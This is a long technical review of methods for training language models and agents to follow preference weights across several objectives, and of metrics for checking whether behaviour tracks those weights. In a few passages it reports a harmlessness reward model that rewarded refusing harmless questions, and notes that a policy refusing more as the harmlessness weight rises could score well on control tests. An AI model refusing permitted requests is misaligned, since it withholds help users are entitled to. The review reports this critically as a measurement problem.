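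The resulting model offered better trade-offs than SteerLM at every verbosity level tested, according to Wang and colleagues' own reward model. It also beat SteerLM on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but did only about as well as a model trained without any vector. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model rate responses differently. Still, the benchmark result shows that adding the vector didn't make the model much worse in general.

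### Choosing weights and rewarding replies that suit them

Gupta and colleagues' method, MO-ODPO, starts from the weights. In each training step, the program draws a set of weights at random, rounds them to one decimal place and writes them in front of the prompt. The current policy writes two replies. Reward models score both without seeing the weights, and the reply with the higher weighted total becomes the winner, y⁺, while the other becomes the loser, y⁻. The program then adjusts the policy to reduce

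−log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x, w) / π₀(y⁺ | x, w)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x, w) / π₀(y⁻ | x, w)] )

where π₀ is the policy before training, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the formula holds the policy near π₀. This formula, called direct preference optimisation or DPO, makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable.

In the wasp example, reply A wins when the helpfulness weight is 0.8 and reply B wins when it is 0.2. If the policy ignored the weights, training on these two preferences would push it in opposite directions, and the updates would largely cancel. The policy can fit both preferences only by using the weights.

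Gupta and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 models on two tasks and tested them at 11 weights. MO-ODPO gave better trade-offs than Rewards-in-Context, Rewarded Soups and a policy trained with the same prompts but ordinary reinforcement learning. Averaging two specialist models trained with DPO gave higher scores on each single objective but worse combinations of scores. Gupta and colleagues note that the weights can guide a reply but don't guarantee its result.

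When Lee and colleagues tried MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B, the policy gave almost the same trade-off at every weight, even after four epochs. They argue that the weights change the winner only if the model already writes pairs of replies like A and B, where each reply is better on a different objective. The formula also ignores the size of the win, so A's win by 0.20 at a weight of 0.8 counts the same as its win by 0.01 at 0.61. Lee and colleagues blame the failure on their own setup, because they trained only small adapters, while Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. The failure suggests that how well the method works depends heavily on the starting model.

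MOC, the method from He and colleagues, uses the weighted total as the reward, so a bigger win counts for more. The program samples a weight vector and adjusts the policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to earn a higher total. He and colleagues found that rewarding the weighted total can leave a policy with very few behaviours. In their test, a simulated fisherman can fish or gather wood. They trained nine separate policies on weighted totals, with wood weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective or the other dominated the results.

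Suppose an hour's work brings in either one fish or one load of wood, and the weights are 0.6 for wood and 0.4 for fish. Gathering wood all day yields 0.6 an hour, while spending 60% of the time on wood and 40% on fish yields 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The best policy is to gather only wood when wood's weight is above 0.5 and only fish when it is below, so even a policy that used its weights perfectly would have just two behaviours.

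This is why MOC also penalises average rewards that are too far from the weights. In each update, the program calculates how much importance to give the weighted total and the penalty. The exact calculation produces a step that improves both whenever such a step exists. MOC uses an approximation that needs less computation, because the exact calculation needs too much in a large language model. In the fishing test, one MOC policy came close to the requested proportions of fish and wood.

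### Which weights should training use?

MO-ODPO samples preference weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard method. With two objectives and the same parameter a for both, a = 1 makes all weights equally likely. Lower values of a favour extreme weights, and higher values favour balanced ones. For example, the first objective gets a weight above 0.8 in about 30% of draws at a = 0.5, 20% at a = 1 and 2% at a = 5.

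Gupta and colleagues found that a poor setting can make the policy collapse, and that the right setting depends on the task. When they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, a low setting produced a policy that could write only very helpful or very harmless replies, while a higher setting let it also write replies in between. On summaries, a higher setting made the policy's outputs cluster around a single trade-off. They had to try several settings to find the best ones, which were 1.0 for the first task and 0.7 for the second.

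Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, published in October 2026, adjusts the distribution of sampled weights during training. They worry that training on an average can sacrifice performance at weights that come up rarely. Suppose 10% of the sampled weights are hard to serve well. A change that lowers the policy's score by 1 point at those weights and raises it by 1 point at the others raises the average by 0.8 points, so ordinary training would favour it.

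MAESTRO trains the policy for the following objective:

max over θ, min over a, of the average of w · J(θ, w), with w drawn from Dirichlet(a)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, J(θ, w) is the list of average rewards the policy earns when it receives weights w, and a now contains a separate setting for each objective. Training adjusts the policy to raise the average weighted reward. It also trains a small second learner, the adversary, which controls a, to lower that reward by picking weights at which the policy does badly.

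Both settings start at 1. In each round, the policy first answers eight prompts with weights drawn from the current distribution. The program converts each reward into a number between 0 and 1 that shows how it compares with the others in the batch, which stops a reward with a larger scale from dominating. It then computes the weighted totals. If the replies with high harmlessness weights did worse than average, the program raises the harmlessness setting, so that such weights come up more often:

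aᵢ ← aᵢ × exp(−η gᵢ)

Here gᵢ estimates how the average total would change if aᵢ increased, and η is the step size, which is 0.1 with two objectives. The policy then answers 64 prompts with weights drawn from the new distribution, and PPO updates the policy to earn a higher weighted reward. The adversary controls a distribution rather than picking the single worst weight, because that weight could change sharply from one round to the next.

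One weakness of the objective is that it targets low scores, though the policy can't always do better where its score is low. A perfect policy in the wasp example scores 0.8 at a helpfulness weight of 0 and 0.9 at a weight of 1, but only 0.62 at a weight of 0.6, where A and B tie. An adversary that seeks the lowest score would focus training near 0.6, where the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Comparing each score with the best possible one would avoid this, but finding the best possible score requires training a separate model for each weight.

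The method still works well in Lee and colleagues' experiments. They trained LLaMA-2-7B to answer user questions from the BeaverTails dataset and tested it at 11 weights. The table shows the hypervolume and the lowest weighted score across those weights, averaged over five runs. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups in which each specialist model trains on a lopsided mixture of the objectives.

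| Method | Harmless–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest score | Humour–helpful: hypervolume | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.76 | 8.87 | 1.08 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 |

We would expect the adversary to produce this gain in the lowest score. On Reddit summaries, where the objectives hardly conflict, MAESTRO had about the same hypervolume as Bone Soups (1.48 against 1.47), and its average weighted score ranked third.

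The ranking of the other methods is tentative. Panacea beat Rewarded Soups by a wide margin in Zhong and colleagues' tests, but it has the lower hypervolume on both pairs of objectives in Lee and colleagues' tests. Lee and colleagues had to write their own version of Panacea, which may explain part of the difference. MAESTRO's lead over Panacea could be smaller with the original version.

To test the adversary separately, Lee and colleagues trained the same policy with three fixed distributions, this time on the HH-RLHF dataset. For harmlessness and helpfulness, a = 5 was the best of the three, and MAESTRO was modestly better. For humour and helpfulness, a = 5 was the worst, and MAESTRO beat all three by a wide margin. Another fixed setting might have come closer, but finding it takes several training runs, while MAESTRO takes only one.

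MAESTRO took 8.95 hours of GPU time to train, while training a separate model for each of the 11 weights took 101.94 hours, or about 9.3 hours per model. Training one model to handle every weight therefore took about as long as training a model for a single weight. MAESTRO saves time over separate models mostly because it needs only one run, so someone who wanted only two trade-offs would save about half the GPU time. The other methods in the table took between 18.5 and 20.4 hours.

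Lee and colleagues also tested whether the policy had learned to use the weights in general or only for the objectives it was trained on. They took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and prompted it for humour and helpfulness, then did the reverse with a second policy. Both policies covered most of a range of trade-offs. The base model hardly responded to the same prompts, and its range was a quarter to a fifth as wide.

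They conclude that MAESTRO learns to read a stated preference and act on it. A simpler possible explanation is that the policy only learned to write less when the helpfulness percentage fell. This would also work fairly well on the new pair, because both pairs include helpfulness and the humour reward favours short, casual replies. A transfer test with two entirely new objectives, neither linked to length, would distinguish these explanations.

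In another test, Lee and colleagues scored each method's existing replies with reward models that none of the methods had trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the trade-offs from Rewards-in-Context became much worse than those from the reinforcement learning methods. Rewards-in-Context learns to reproduce particular scores from particular reward models, so it seems to have depended more on those models' quirks.

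On HH-RLHF, the original harmlessness model gave high scores for refusing harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while the new model penalised those refusals. This affected every method, so Lee and colleagues regard BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right, as the fairer comparison. Rewards-in-Context also did badly on BeaverTails.

### Relabelling with the trade-off achieved

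Another way to get more training examples is to change the vector after an attempt, which is called hindsight relabelling. In reinforcement learning, an agent that tries to reach one place and ends up in another can still learn from the attempt if the program records the second place as the goal. With preference weights, the program replaces the weights the agent received with the trade-off it achieved.

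The analogy is weak because reaching a place by accident is still a way to reach it, whereas a robot that shuffles forward and falls over hasn't shown the best way to satisfy any preference. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested the technique with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, mostly robots learning to move. Relabelling harmed 19 of the 36 combinations, helped one and had no clear effect on 16. The worst loss was about four standard deviations.

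These results, including the 19 harmful cases, already exclude the effect of a bug that Bonin and colleagues found in the usual relabelling method. The method replaces negative entries with zero before scaling the achieved rewards into weights. An objective such as saving energy usually has only negative rewards, because the agent is penalised for the energy it uses, so the relabelled weight on it was always zero. On one task with a four-legged robot, relabelling lowered performance by 1.41 standard deviations with the bug and did no measurable harm without it.

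Bonin and colleagues attribute the remaining harm to what they call preference coverage collapse, in which the training data covers only a narrow range of weights. An agent that keeps falling over in the same way keeps producing the same trade-off, so relabelling fills its memory with nearly identical weights. The critic, the network that estimates future rewards, then gets little training on any others.

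They measure it with "abandoned preference mass", which is the share of the many weights tested for which the best weighted return available from the relabelled agent is less than 90% of that from a normally trained agent. It averaged 69% in the harmed cases. Across the 32 cases with usable data, its correlation with the effect on performance was −0.73. This is weak evidence about the cause, since both numbers come from the same returns and Bonin and colleagues say that one partly restates the other.

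The tests of the training data are more convincing. On one task with a hopping robot, relabelling half of the examples did no harm, relabelling three quarters did a little, and relabelling all of them lowered performance by about 3.5 standard deviations. Keeping the original weights on a minority of examples was enough to preserve most of the agent's range. The critic learned the narrow range well, with smaller prediction errors on relabelled examples in 34 of the 36 combinations, which suggests that noisy examples did not cause the harm.

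The repair is to mix the two sets of weights:

w used = 0.75 × w requested + 0.25 × w achieved

If the agent received (0.5, 0.5) and achieved (0.9, 0.1), the program trains it on (0.6, 0.4), which gives the achieved vector a weight of 0.25. With the same weight in every case, 16 of the 19 cases that relabelling had harmed recovered, and the average abandoned preference mass in the harmed cases fell to 6%. In the one case that relabelling had helped, the gain rose from about 1 standard deviation to 2.4. One case that relabelling hadn't affected got worse. These results come from simulated control tasks with two or three objectives, so a weight of 0.25 may not suit other problems.

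SteerLM also labels each example with what it achieved, but its labels are target scores. A reply that scored 4 for helpfulness is therefore a correct training example for that score, even if the reply is bad. With preference weights, the model should produce the best available output for those weights, so an example that achieved a certain balance may be a poor answer for someone who wants that balance.

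### Adding up the objectives too early

Training can also lose information about the separate objectives when it combines them to calculate each update. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) study this problem in PPO in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose an action turns out better than expected for speed, with an advantage of +1, and worse than expected for energy use, with an advantage of −0.9. With equal weights, the total is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.05. The sizes of the two weighted advantages add up to 0.95, so about 95% of the signal cancels. In their experiments, combining the objectives at this stage cancelled up to 50–65% of the signal.

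Cancelling can be reasonable, because if an action helps one objective about as much as it hurts another and the two have equal weights, there is little reason to make that action more or less likely. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that adding the objectives early or late gives exactly the same update unless PPO's clipping takes effect. Clipping stops PPO from pushing an action's probability further in the favoured direction once it has moved past a limit, which was 20% in these experiments.

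Suppose the action in the example has already become more than 20% more probable. If PPO adds the advantages first, the total is positive and clipping removes the whole update. If it clips each objective separately, the push from speed disappears but the push from energy use remains, at −0.45, and makes the action less probable. Ambadkar and colleagues see this as preserving a useful signal that is lost when the advantages are added first. But the weighted total slightly favours the action, so clipping separately pushes against the stated preference. It may help by limiting large changes rather than by following the weights more exactly.

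The D3PO method clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. The D3PO paper compares this with adding the advantages first, and with an intermediate version that puts the advantages on a common scale before adding them. The table gives hypervolume in hundreds of thousands, averaged over five runs.

| Simulated robot | Add first | Rescale, then add | Clip separately, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
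| Humanoid | 1.50 | 2.67 | 3.76 |
| Ant | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| Hopper | 1.23 | 1.25 | 1.30 |

The gain from adding late is large for the humanoid, where adding early left the policy with a single trade-off, and small for the hopper. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In one of Huang and colleagues' two simulators, adding late halved the response to the weights. MAESTRO adds its advantages before clipping and still responds to its weights. Adding early can therefore seriously weaken a policy's response to the weights, but it doesn't always do so.

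D3PO also penalises the policy directly for ignoring its weights. During training, the program takes the current weights w and changes them slightly to get w′. It then measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ between the two, and adds the penalty

(difference in behaviour − k × difference in weights)²

where k is a constant. A policy that ignores the weights has no difference in behaviour, so it pays a penalty whenever k is above zero. Without the penalty, the humanoid policy again collapsed to a single trade-off, and its hypervolume fell from 3.76 to 2.32. Values of k of 0.1 and 1 worked about equally well. At k = 0, the penalty discourages any response to the weights, and the policy collapsed too.

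The penalty requires behaviour to change with the weights but doesn't specify how. A robot that slowed down when the weight on speed went up could satisfy it just as well as one that sped up, so training still needs the weighted rewards to make behaviour change in the right direction.

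## Does behaviour follow the vector when it is measured?

Researchers can test whether a model follows its value vector by running it with many different vectors and comparing each outcome with the vector used. The scores most often published for agents either omit this comparison or are based on a version of it that can hide failures.

### Scores that can miss a policy that ignores its weights

Hypervolume depends only on the set of outcomes. In the wasp example, replies A and B dominate a region with an area of 0.48, measured from (0, 0). A policy that wrote A when users wanted harmlessness and B when they wanted helpfulness would do the opposite of what they asked, but its hypervolume would still be 0.48. A policy that ignored its weights and always wrote a reply with scores (0.7, 0.7) would have a hypervolume of 0.49, slightly higher than that of a policy that switched between A and B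 exactly as asked.

Expected utility does use the weights, but it assumes that someone picks the best outcome for them:

EU = average over w of the highest w · v among the outcomes v

With test weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the policy that swaps A and B has expected utility scores of 0.76 and 0.74, an average of 0.75. The replies it produces for those weights score only 0.56 and 0.34, an average of 0.45. Expected utility suits a user who can see all the outcomes and choose one, but a user who enters weights gets only the outcome the policy produces for them.

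Cosine similarity measures the angle between each outcome and its weights, and equals 1 when the two have the same proportions. But with two objectives and positive scores, a balanced outcome is never more than 45 degrees from any weights, so the policy whose outcome is always (0.7, 0.7) gets 0.86 at both test weights. Cosine similarity also doesn't show whether an agent delivered too much or too little of an objective.

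The lowest weighted score that Lee and colleagues reported for MAESTRO is based on the replies the model wrote, so it would expose the policy that swaps A and B. It might not expose the constant policy, which scores 0.7 at every weight.

### Rank correlation

De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) propose a more direct test in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. They define controllability as the degree to which changes in preference produce the desired changes in behaviour, and they measure it separately for each objective d:

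ρ_d = cov(R(W_d), R(V_d)) / (σ(R(W_d)) × σ(R(V_d)))

W_d is the list of weights the agent received for the objective, and V_d is the list of returns it achieved on it. R replaces each number with its rank from lowest to highest, cov is the covariance, and σ is the standard deviation. The result is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if a higher weight always goes with a higher return, −1 if it always goes with a lower return, and about 0 if there is no trend either way.

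For example, suppose a robot receives speed weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and reaches speeds of 5, 9, 7 and 12. The weights have ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and the speeds have ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, so the rank correlation is 0.8.

Even an agent that uses its weights perfectly can have a correlation below 1. In the wasp example, suppose a perfect policy that writes B at the tie is tested at 11 helpfulness weights from 0 to 1. It writes B at the seven lowest weights and A at the four highest. Because many of its returns are tied, the correlation is only about 0.84. With three objectives, the return on one can also depend on how the remaining weight is divided between the other two. A correlation of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret, but a correlation near or below zero is a clear warning that the agent may not be following its weights.

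### Tetris, Snake and a battle arena

The study from May 2026 tested the measure on three video games, with three objectives in each. In Tetris, agents earn rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes share a grid. They earn rewards for eating food or the remains of other snakes and lose points for collisions. In the battle arena, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with rewards for experience points and enemy towers and a penalty for dying.

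The main agent, MOPPO, is a version of PPO that takes preference weights as an input. De las Heras Molins and colleagues compared it with two baselines whose networks don't receive the weights. One is ordinary PPO trained on a single fixed reward, and the other is MOPPO trained with varying preference weights. For each game and method, they trained 30 agents and kept the best runs, judged by success in the game and by return at equal weights. They tested these at 30 evenly spaced sets of weights.

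| Game and agent | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, MOPPO | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
| Tetris, MOPPO without weights | 0.12 | 5.71 | 0.65 |
| Tetris, PPO | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Snake, MOPPO | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 |
| Snake, MOPPO without weights | 0.31 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
| Snake, PPO | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Arena, MOPPO | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Arena, MOPPO without weights | 0.34 | 1.65 | 0.76 |
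| Arena, PPO | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 |

PPO has the highest hypervolume and expected utility in Snake and the arena, even though users cannot control it. De las Heras Molins and colleagues conclude that the usual scores do not consistently identify the one controllable agent. But PPO leads partly because it plays better, which hypervolume is supposed to reward, and in the arena it also trained without the penalty for dying. MOPPO without weights is a closer comparison for the agent with weights, which does better on all three scores in every game.

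The scores still misrepresent how well that agent follows its weights. In Snake, giving the agent the weights more than tripled the hypervolume, but the agent followed only one of the three.

| Game | Objective | Reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once | 0 to 1 | 0.87 |
| Tetris | Drop pieces quickly | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Tetris | Rotate pieces | 0.01 | 0.70 |
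| Snake | Avoid collisions | −1 per collision | 0.96 |
| Snake | Eat food | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| Snake | Eat other snakes' remains | 0.01 | −0.66 |
| Arena | Gain experience | 0.0017 | 0.74 |
| Arena | Avoid dying | −1 per death | 0.52 |
| Arena | Destroy towers | 4.53 | 0.06 |

The correlations for food and towers are small enough to be due to chance, but the correlation for remains is not. A user who raised the weight on remains would usually get snakes that ate fewer of them.

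In Tetris, the agent responded to a change in weights during a game. Halfway through a 1,000-step game, the researchers changed the weights from an equal split between clearing lines and dropping pieces to rotation alone. After a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory of earlier steps, the agent rotated pieces much more often.

They suggest three possible causes of poor control: badly designed rewards, problems in training and limits set by the game itself. For the snakes' remains they suspect the reward design, which is plausible given the sizes of the rewards. If the weight is 0.9 on remains and 0.05 on collisions, eating remains adds 0.009 to the reward and a collision subtracts 0.05, so one collision outweighs eating remains five times. Raising the weight on remains also lowers the weight on collisions. Snakes may then crash sooner and have less time to eat, although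 more crashes would also leave more remains on the grid. The study didn't test this explanation. Reward size can't be the only cause, because experience points have the smallest reward in the table and a correlation of 0.74.

The agents were also the best of many, so the correlations may not be typical of a single training run. They were chosen for how well they played at equal weights, not for how well they followed changes in the weights.

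### Wider coverage with weaker control

In *GraphAllocBench*, a separate benchmark, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (January 2026) found that hypervolume can rise while control gets worse. Agents run a simulated city and receive preference weights for its objectives. At each step, they add or remove production for some demand, such as a food bank, using limited resources.

The benchmark's ordering score is also based on Spearman's correlation. A program raises one objective's weight from 0 to 1 in steps, draws the other weights at random and checks whether the return on that objective rises. It rescales each correlation to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no relationship, and averages the results over all objectives.

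Jiang and colleagues compared a plain network with a graph network on three large problems with 100 demands and 100 resources. The graph network explicitly represents the links between resources and demands, and this version uses a learned method to summarise the whole graph.

| Problem | Hypervolume, plain (millions) | Hypervolume, graph (millions) | Ordering score, plain | Ordering score, graph |
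|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 | 14.2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 | 14.6 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 | 33.7 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The graph network roughly quadrupled the hypervolume, but its ordering score was lower on every problem. On the last problem it scored 0.54, which is about 0.08 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. The graph network received the weights at the start, at the end and in the step that summarises the graph, while the plain network received them only once, alongside the description of the city. Giving a network the weights in more places therefore doesn't ensure that it follows them better.

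Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of an agent's outcomes that were not dominated by another of its own outcomes. On the large problems, this share was only 11–20% for every network. For the rest, the user could have done better by entering different weights.

Coverage and control don't always conflict. On the simplest problem, the benchmark's own PPO agent scored perfectly on both. The ordering score is an average, so it can hide differences between objectives. Averaging the three correlations from Snake in the same way gives 0.52, which looks like no control, although the agent followed the weight on collisions almost perfectly.

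### Right direction, wrong distance

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the results, so it can be perfect even if behaviour barely changes. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, found a case close to this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to reply with a requested emotional tone, given as targets between −1 and 1 for valence (how pleasant the tone is) and arousal (how excited it is). A separate model measured the tone of the replies.

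The gain is the slope of the measured tone against the requested tone, so a gain of 1 means that the tone changes by exactly as much as the request. For valence, the correlation between the requested and measured tone was 0.94 and the rank correlation was 0.84, but the gain was only 0.26. Requests for the most positive tone possible, a valence of 1, produced replies that averaged about 0.19. The gain for arousal was 0.13.

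Replacing the written target with a learned embedding didn't help, so Kim and Khalid looked for the cause in the training data. They had trained the model with DPO on pairs of candidate replies, where the reply closer to the target was preferred. Nearly all the candidates were mild. The most extreme candidate sampled for each prompt had an absolute valence of only about 0.22 on average. Training could reward the less mild of two mild replies, but there were no strongly emotional replies to reward. Lee and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their failure with MO-ODPO.

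Kim and Khalid then sampled targets evenly across the whole range and generated more candidates with more randomness. This raised the valence gain to 0.40, and the same method gave 0.44 on another model, Qwen3-8B. On Llama, the arousal gain hardly changed on average and varied a lot between runs. No people rated the replies, so the differences readers perceive might be larger or smaller than the measured ones.

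Numbers in an ordinary prompt can have a similarly weak effect. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), instructions such as "formality: 2/7" changed the writing less per step, on most of the 35 dimensions tested, than a method that adjusts the text during generation.

### Side effects when rewriting text

A model can also change things it wasn't asked to change. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking language models to rewrite texts. The researchers used fixed formulas to score each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so the results don't depend on another model's judgement.

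The original text, the request and the rewritten text are then three points in the same space, which the paper calls z₀, z* and ẑ. The steering error is the distance from z* to ẑ. It has one part along the direction of the request and another at right angles to it:

miscalibration = error along the request / distance requested

side-effect share = error at right angles to the request / distance moved

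Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.5, and a user wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.8. The difficulty is 0.1 too low and the formality 0.3 too high, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The user requested an increase of 0.4 in difficulty and the text fell 0.1 short, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25. Difficulty and formality both rose by 0.3, a total distance of about 0.42, so the side-effect share is 0.3 / 0.42, or about 0.71, which is its value whenever the unrequested change is as large as the change in the requested direction.

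The main test used 64 texts with 32 requests each. Each request specified changes to three of the four attributes, in words such as "slightly more formal" or "much longer". Chang and colleagues tested models from the GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, all from 2025 or earlier. Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen attribute levels. It also had the lowest median side-effect share among the large models, at 0.718, so even for this model, unrequested changes were typically about as large as requested ones.

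Larger models were more accurate in how far their behaviour moved, but not much more accurate in the direction. In the Llama family, miscalibration fell from 0.667 with 8 billion parameters to 0.455 with 70 billion, while the side-effect share fell only a little. Some miscalibration is unavoidable, because the word "slightly" doesn't specify the exact amount the researchers had in mind.

Some side effects seem to come from attributes that usually occur together. When Llama-3.3-70B was asked to make a text harder to read, it also made the text more formal. Its median error was 0.404 when it was asked to change difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it was asked to change them in opposite directions. The difficulty formula uses the length of words and sentences, while the formality formula uses the mix of parts of speech, so a text can be both difficult and informal.

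### Prompting, resampling and further training

Chang and colleagues tried three ways to reduce these errors in Llama-3.1-8B. More detailed prompts lowered the median miscalibration from 0.667 to as little as 0.444, but side effects remained severe. Telling the model not to change anything else made it worse at making the requested changes.

Best-of-N sampling, where the model writes several versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest error, worked better. With four versions, the 8-billion-parameter model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with a single version. The model can therefore write better versions but rarely does on the first attempt. Each doubling of the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.031, so large improvements require many more versions.

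The reinforcement learning experiments used a simplified task with two attributes, difficulty and formality, and a requested change in only one of them. The table shows averages on texts that the model hadn't trained on.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
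| Trained to reduce the whole error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the whole error reduced that error by 60%, mostly by making the requested changes closer to the right size. The side-effect share rose slightly. It had been low before training partly because the model copied the original text in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects, and the copying stopped after training. A model that always copied would have a miscalibration of 1, close to the original model's 0.986.

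Chang and colleagues also compare side effects between requests to change both attributes in the same direction and requests to change them in opposite directions. They report that training cut the gap from 0.114 to 0.005, which they interpret as more independent control of the two attributes. But the gap closed mainly because the easier, same-direction requests got worse, with their share rising from 0.216 to 0.322. The share for opposite-direction requests barely improved, from 0.330 to 0.317.

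### Tests of models from 2026

Some newer models still miss a requested reading level most of the time. In *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation*, Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues (2026) prompted three models for passages of a given length at one of five reading levels, and scored each passage with the average of four readability formulas. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash reached the right level in 31.6% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 21.1%. Lengths were off by only about 7–12% on average, but their program had raised the requested word count at the lower levels and rejected passages of the wrong length. All three are small or fast models, so stronger ones might do better.

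Adding a feedback loop greatly improved the results. After each version, ordinary code measured the reading level and prompted the model to replace words or restructure sentences. The code rejected edits that lost too many of the original names, numbers and keywords. With this loop, GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 reached the right level in 92.5–98.8% of cases, usually within two rounds. This takes much less computation than writing 128 versions and choosing one. The loop started from existing passages, and the same formulas guided the edits and scored the results, so the study shows control over formula scores rather than over how difficult people find the text.

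Capable models follow a trade-off between two errors much more closely. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models whether patients in written cases needed emergency care. The prompt stated how bad it was to miss an emergency compared with sending someone to hospital unnecessarily, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. A ratio of 10:1 is equivalent to preference weights of about (0.91, 0.09).

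This test has a correct answer for how far behaviour should move. If missing an emergency is c times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the model should send the patient to hospital whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 / (1 + c). At 10:1 the threshold is about 9%, and at 1:10 it is about 91%. Yamin and colleagues asked each model, in a separate conversation, for the probability of an emergency in every case. They worked out which ratio best explained that model's decisions and compared it with the ratio in the prompt.

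The study used 1,248 versions of the cases and 18 combinations of model and reasoning level. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed the stated ratios closely across most of the range, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. Their responses resemble the low gain that Kim and Khalid found, though here the models received the numbers in an ordinary prompt and had no special training.

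Triage is an easy case in one respect, because the decision is yes or no and a model can follow the ratio by moving a single threshold, without changing how it ranks the patients. Success at triage doesn't show that a model can balance five values in a long reply.

Other tests from 2026 mostly measured the direction in which behaviour shifted. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), ten models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shifted in the prompted order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. But *VALUEFLOW* (2026) found that the size of the shift varied widely across ten models, with Claude 4 Sonnet among the least steerable and Grok 4 among the most.

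The newer results therefore show progress in following a stated priority, at least in capable models, but they don't establish whether side effects have become smaller. Zhou and colleagues checked whether edits kept the original facts, but didn't measure changes in attributes such as formality, and the triage decisions had no other attributes to change.

### What agents and language models can each show

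Tests on agents measure how an agent responds to an input it learned to use. The game calculates each reward exactly, and researchers can repeat thousands of episodes with different weights. When the Snake agent responds to a weight in the wrong direction, the cause cannot be an ambiguous prompt or a mistaken judge.

Preference weights don't specify a target outcome, so researchers usually can't say how much an agent's behaviour should have changed. To calculate the agent's error, they would need to know the best possible outcome for each set of weights. Jiang and colleagues could compute the best available outcomes for their smaller cities but not for the largest ones. Side effects are also hard to define because the weights may require a loss on one objective, as with the walking styles that Huang and colleagues tested.

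A request to rewrite a text has a target, so Chang and colleagues could distinguish changes of the wrong size from changes nobody requested. But their models had no special training on such requests, which used words such as "slightly" and "much". Poor results could come from misunderstanding those words as well as from a lack of control. The results are therefore evidence about prompting general-purpose models. A model trained on numerical targets might do better, although Kim and Khalid found that such training can still leave a model well short of its targets.

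## Do the numbers stand for the values they are named after?

A model can follow its value vector closely even if the numbers measure something other than the values they are named after. For example, one of Lee and colleagues' reward models for harmlessness gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions. A policy that refused more questions whenever a user raised the harmlessness weight would do well on a test of controllability, but it might not be less harmful.

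### Where the numbers come from

Sometimes a designer decides what a value means. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) defines three values for a simulated car. Achievement means reaching the destination, safety means respecting pedestrians, and comfort means avoiding bumpy areas. In another of the paper's simulations, firefighters have a value called "proximity", which few users would guess means saving lives at all costs.

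Psychology has a less arbitrary list. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz identifies ten values that people in all cultures recognise, each with a different motivation behind it. Nine of them fall into four groups, and the tenth, hedonism, lies between two of those groups, openness to change and self-enhancement.

| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
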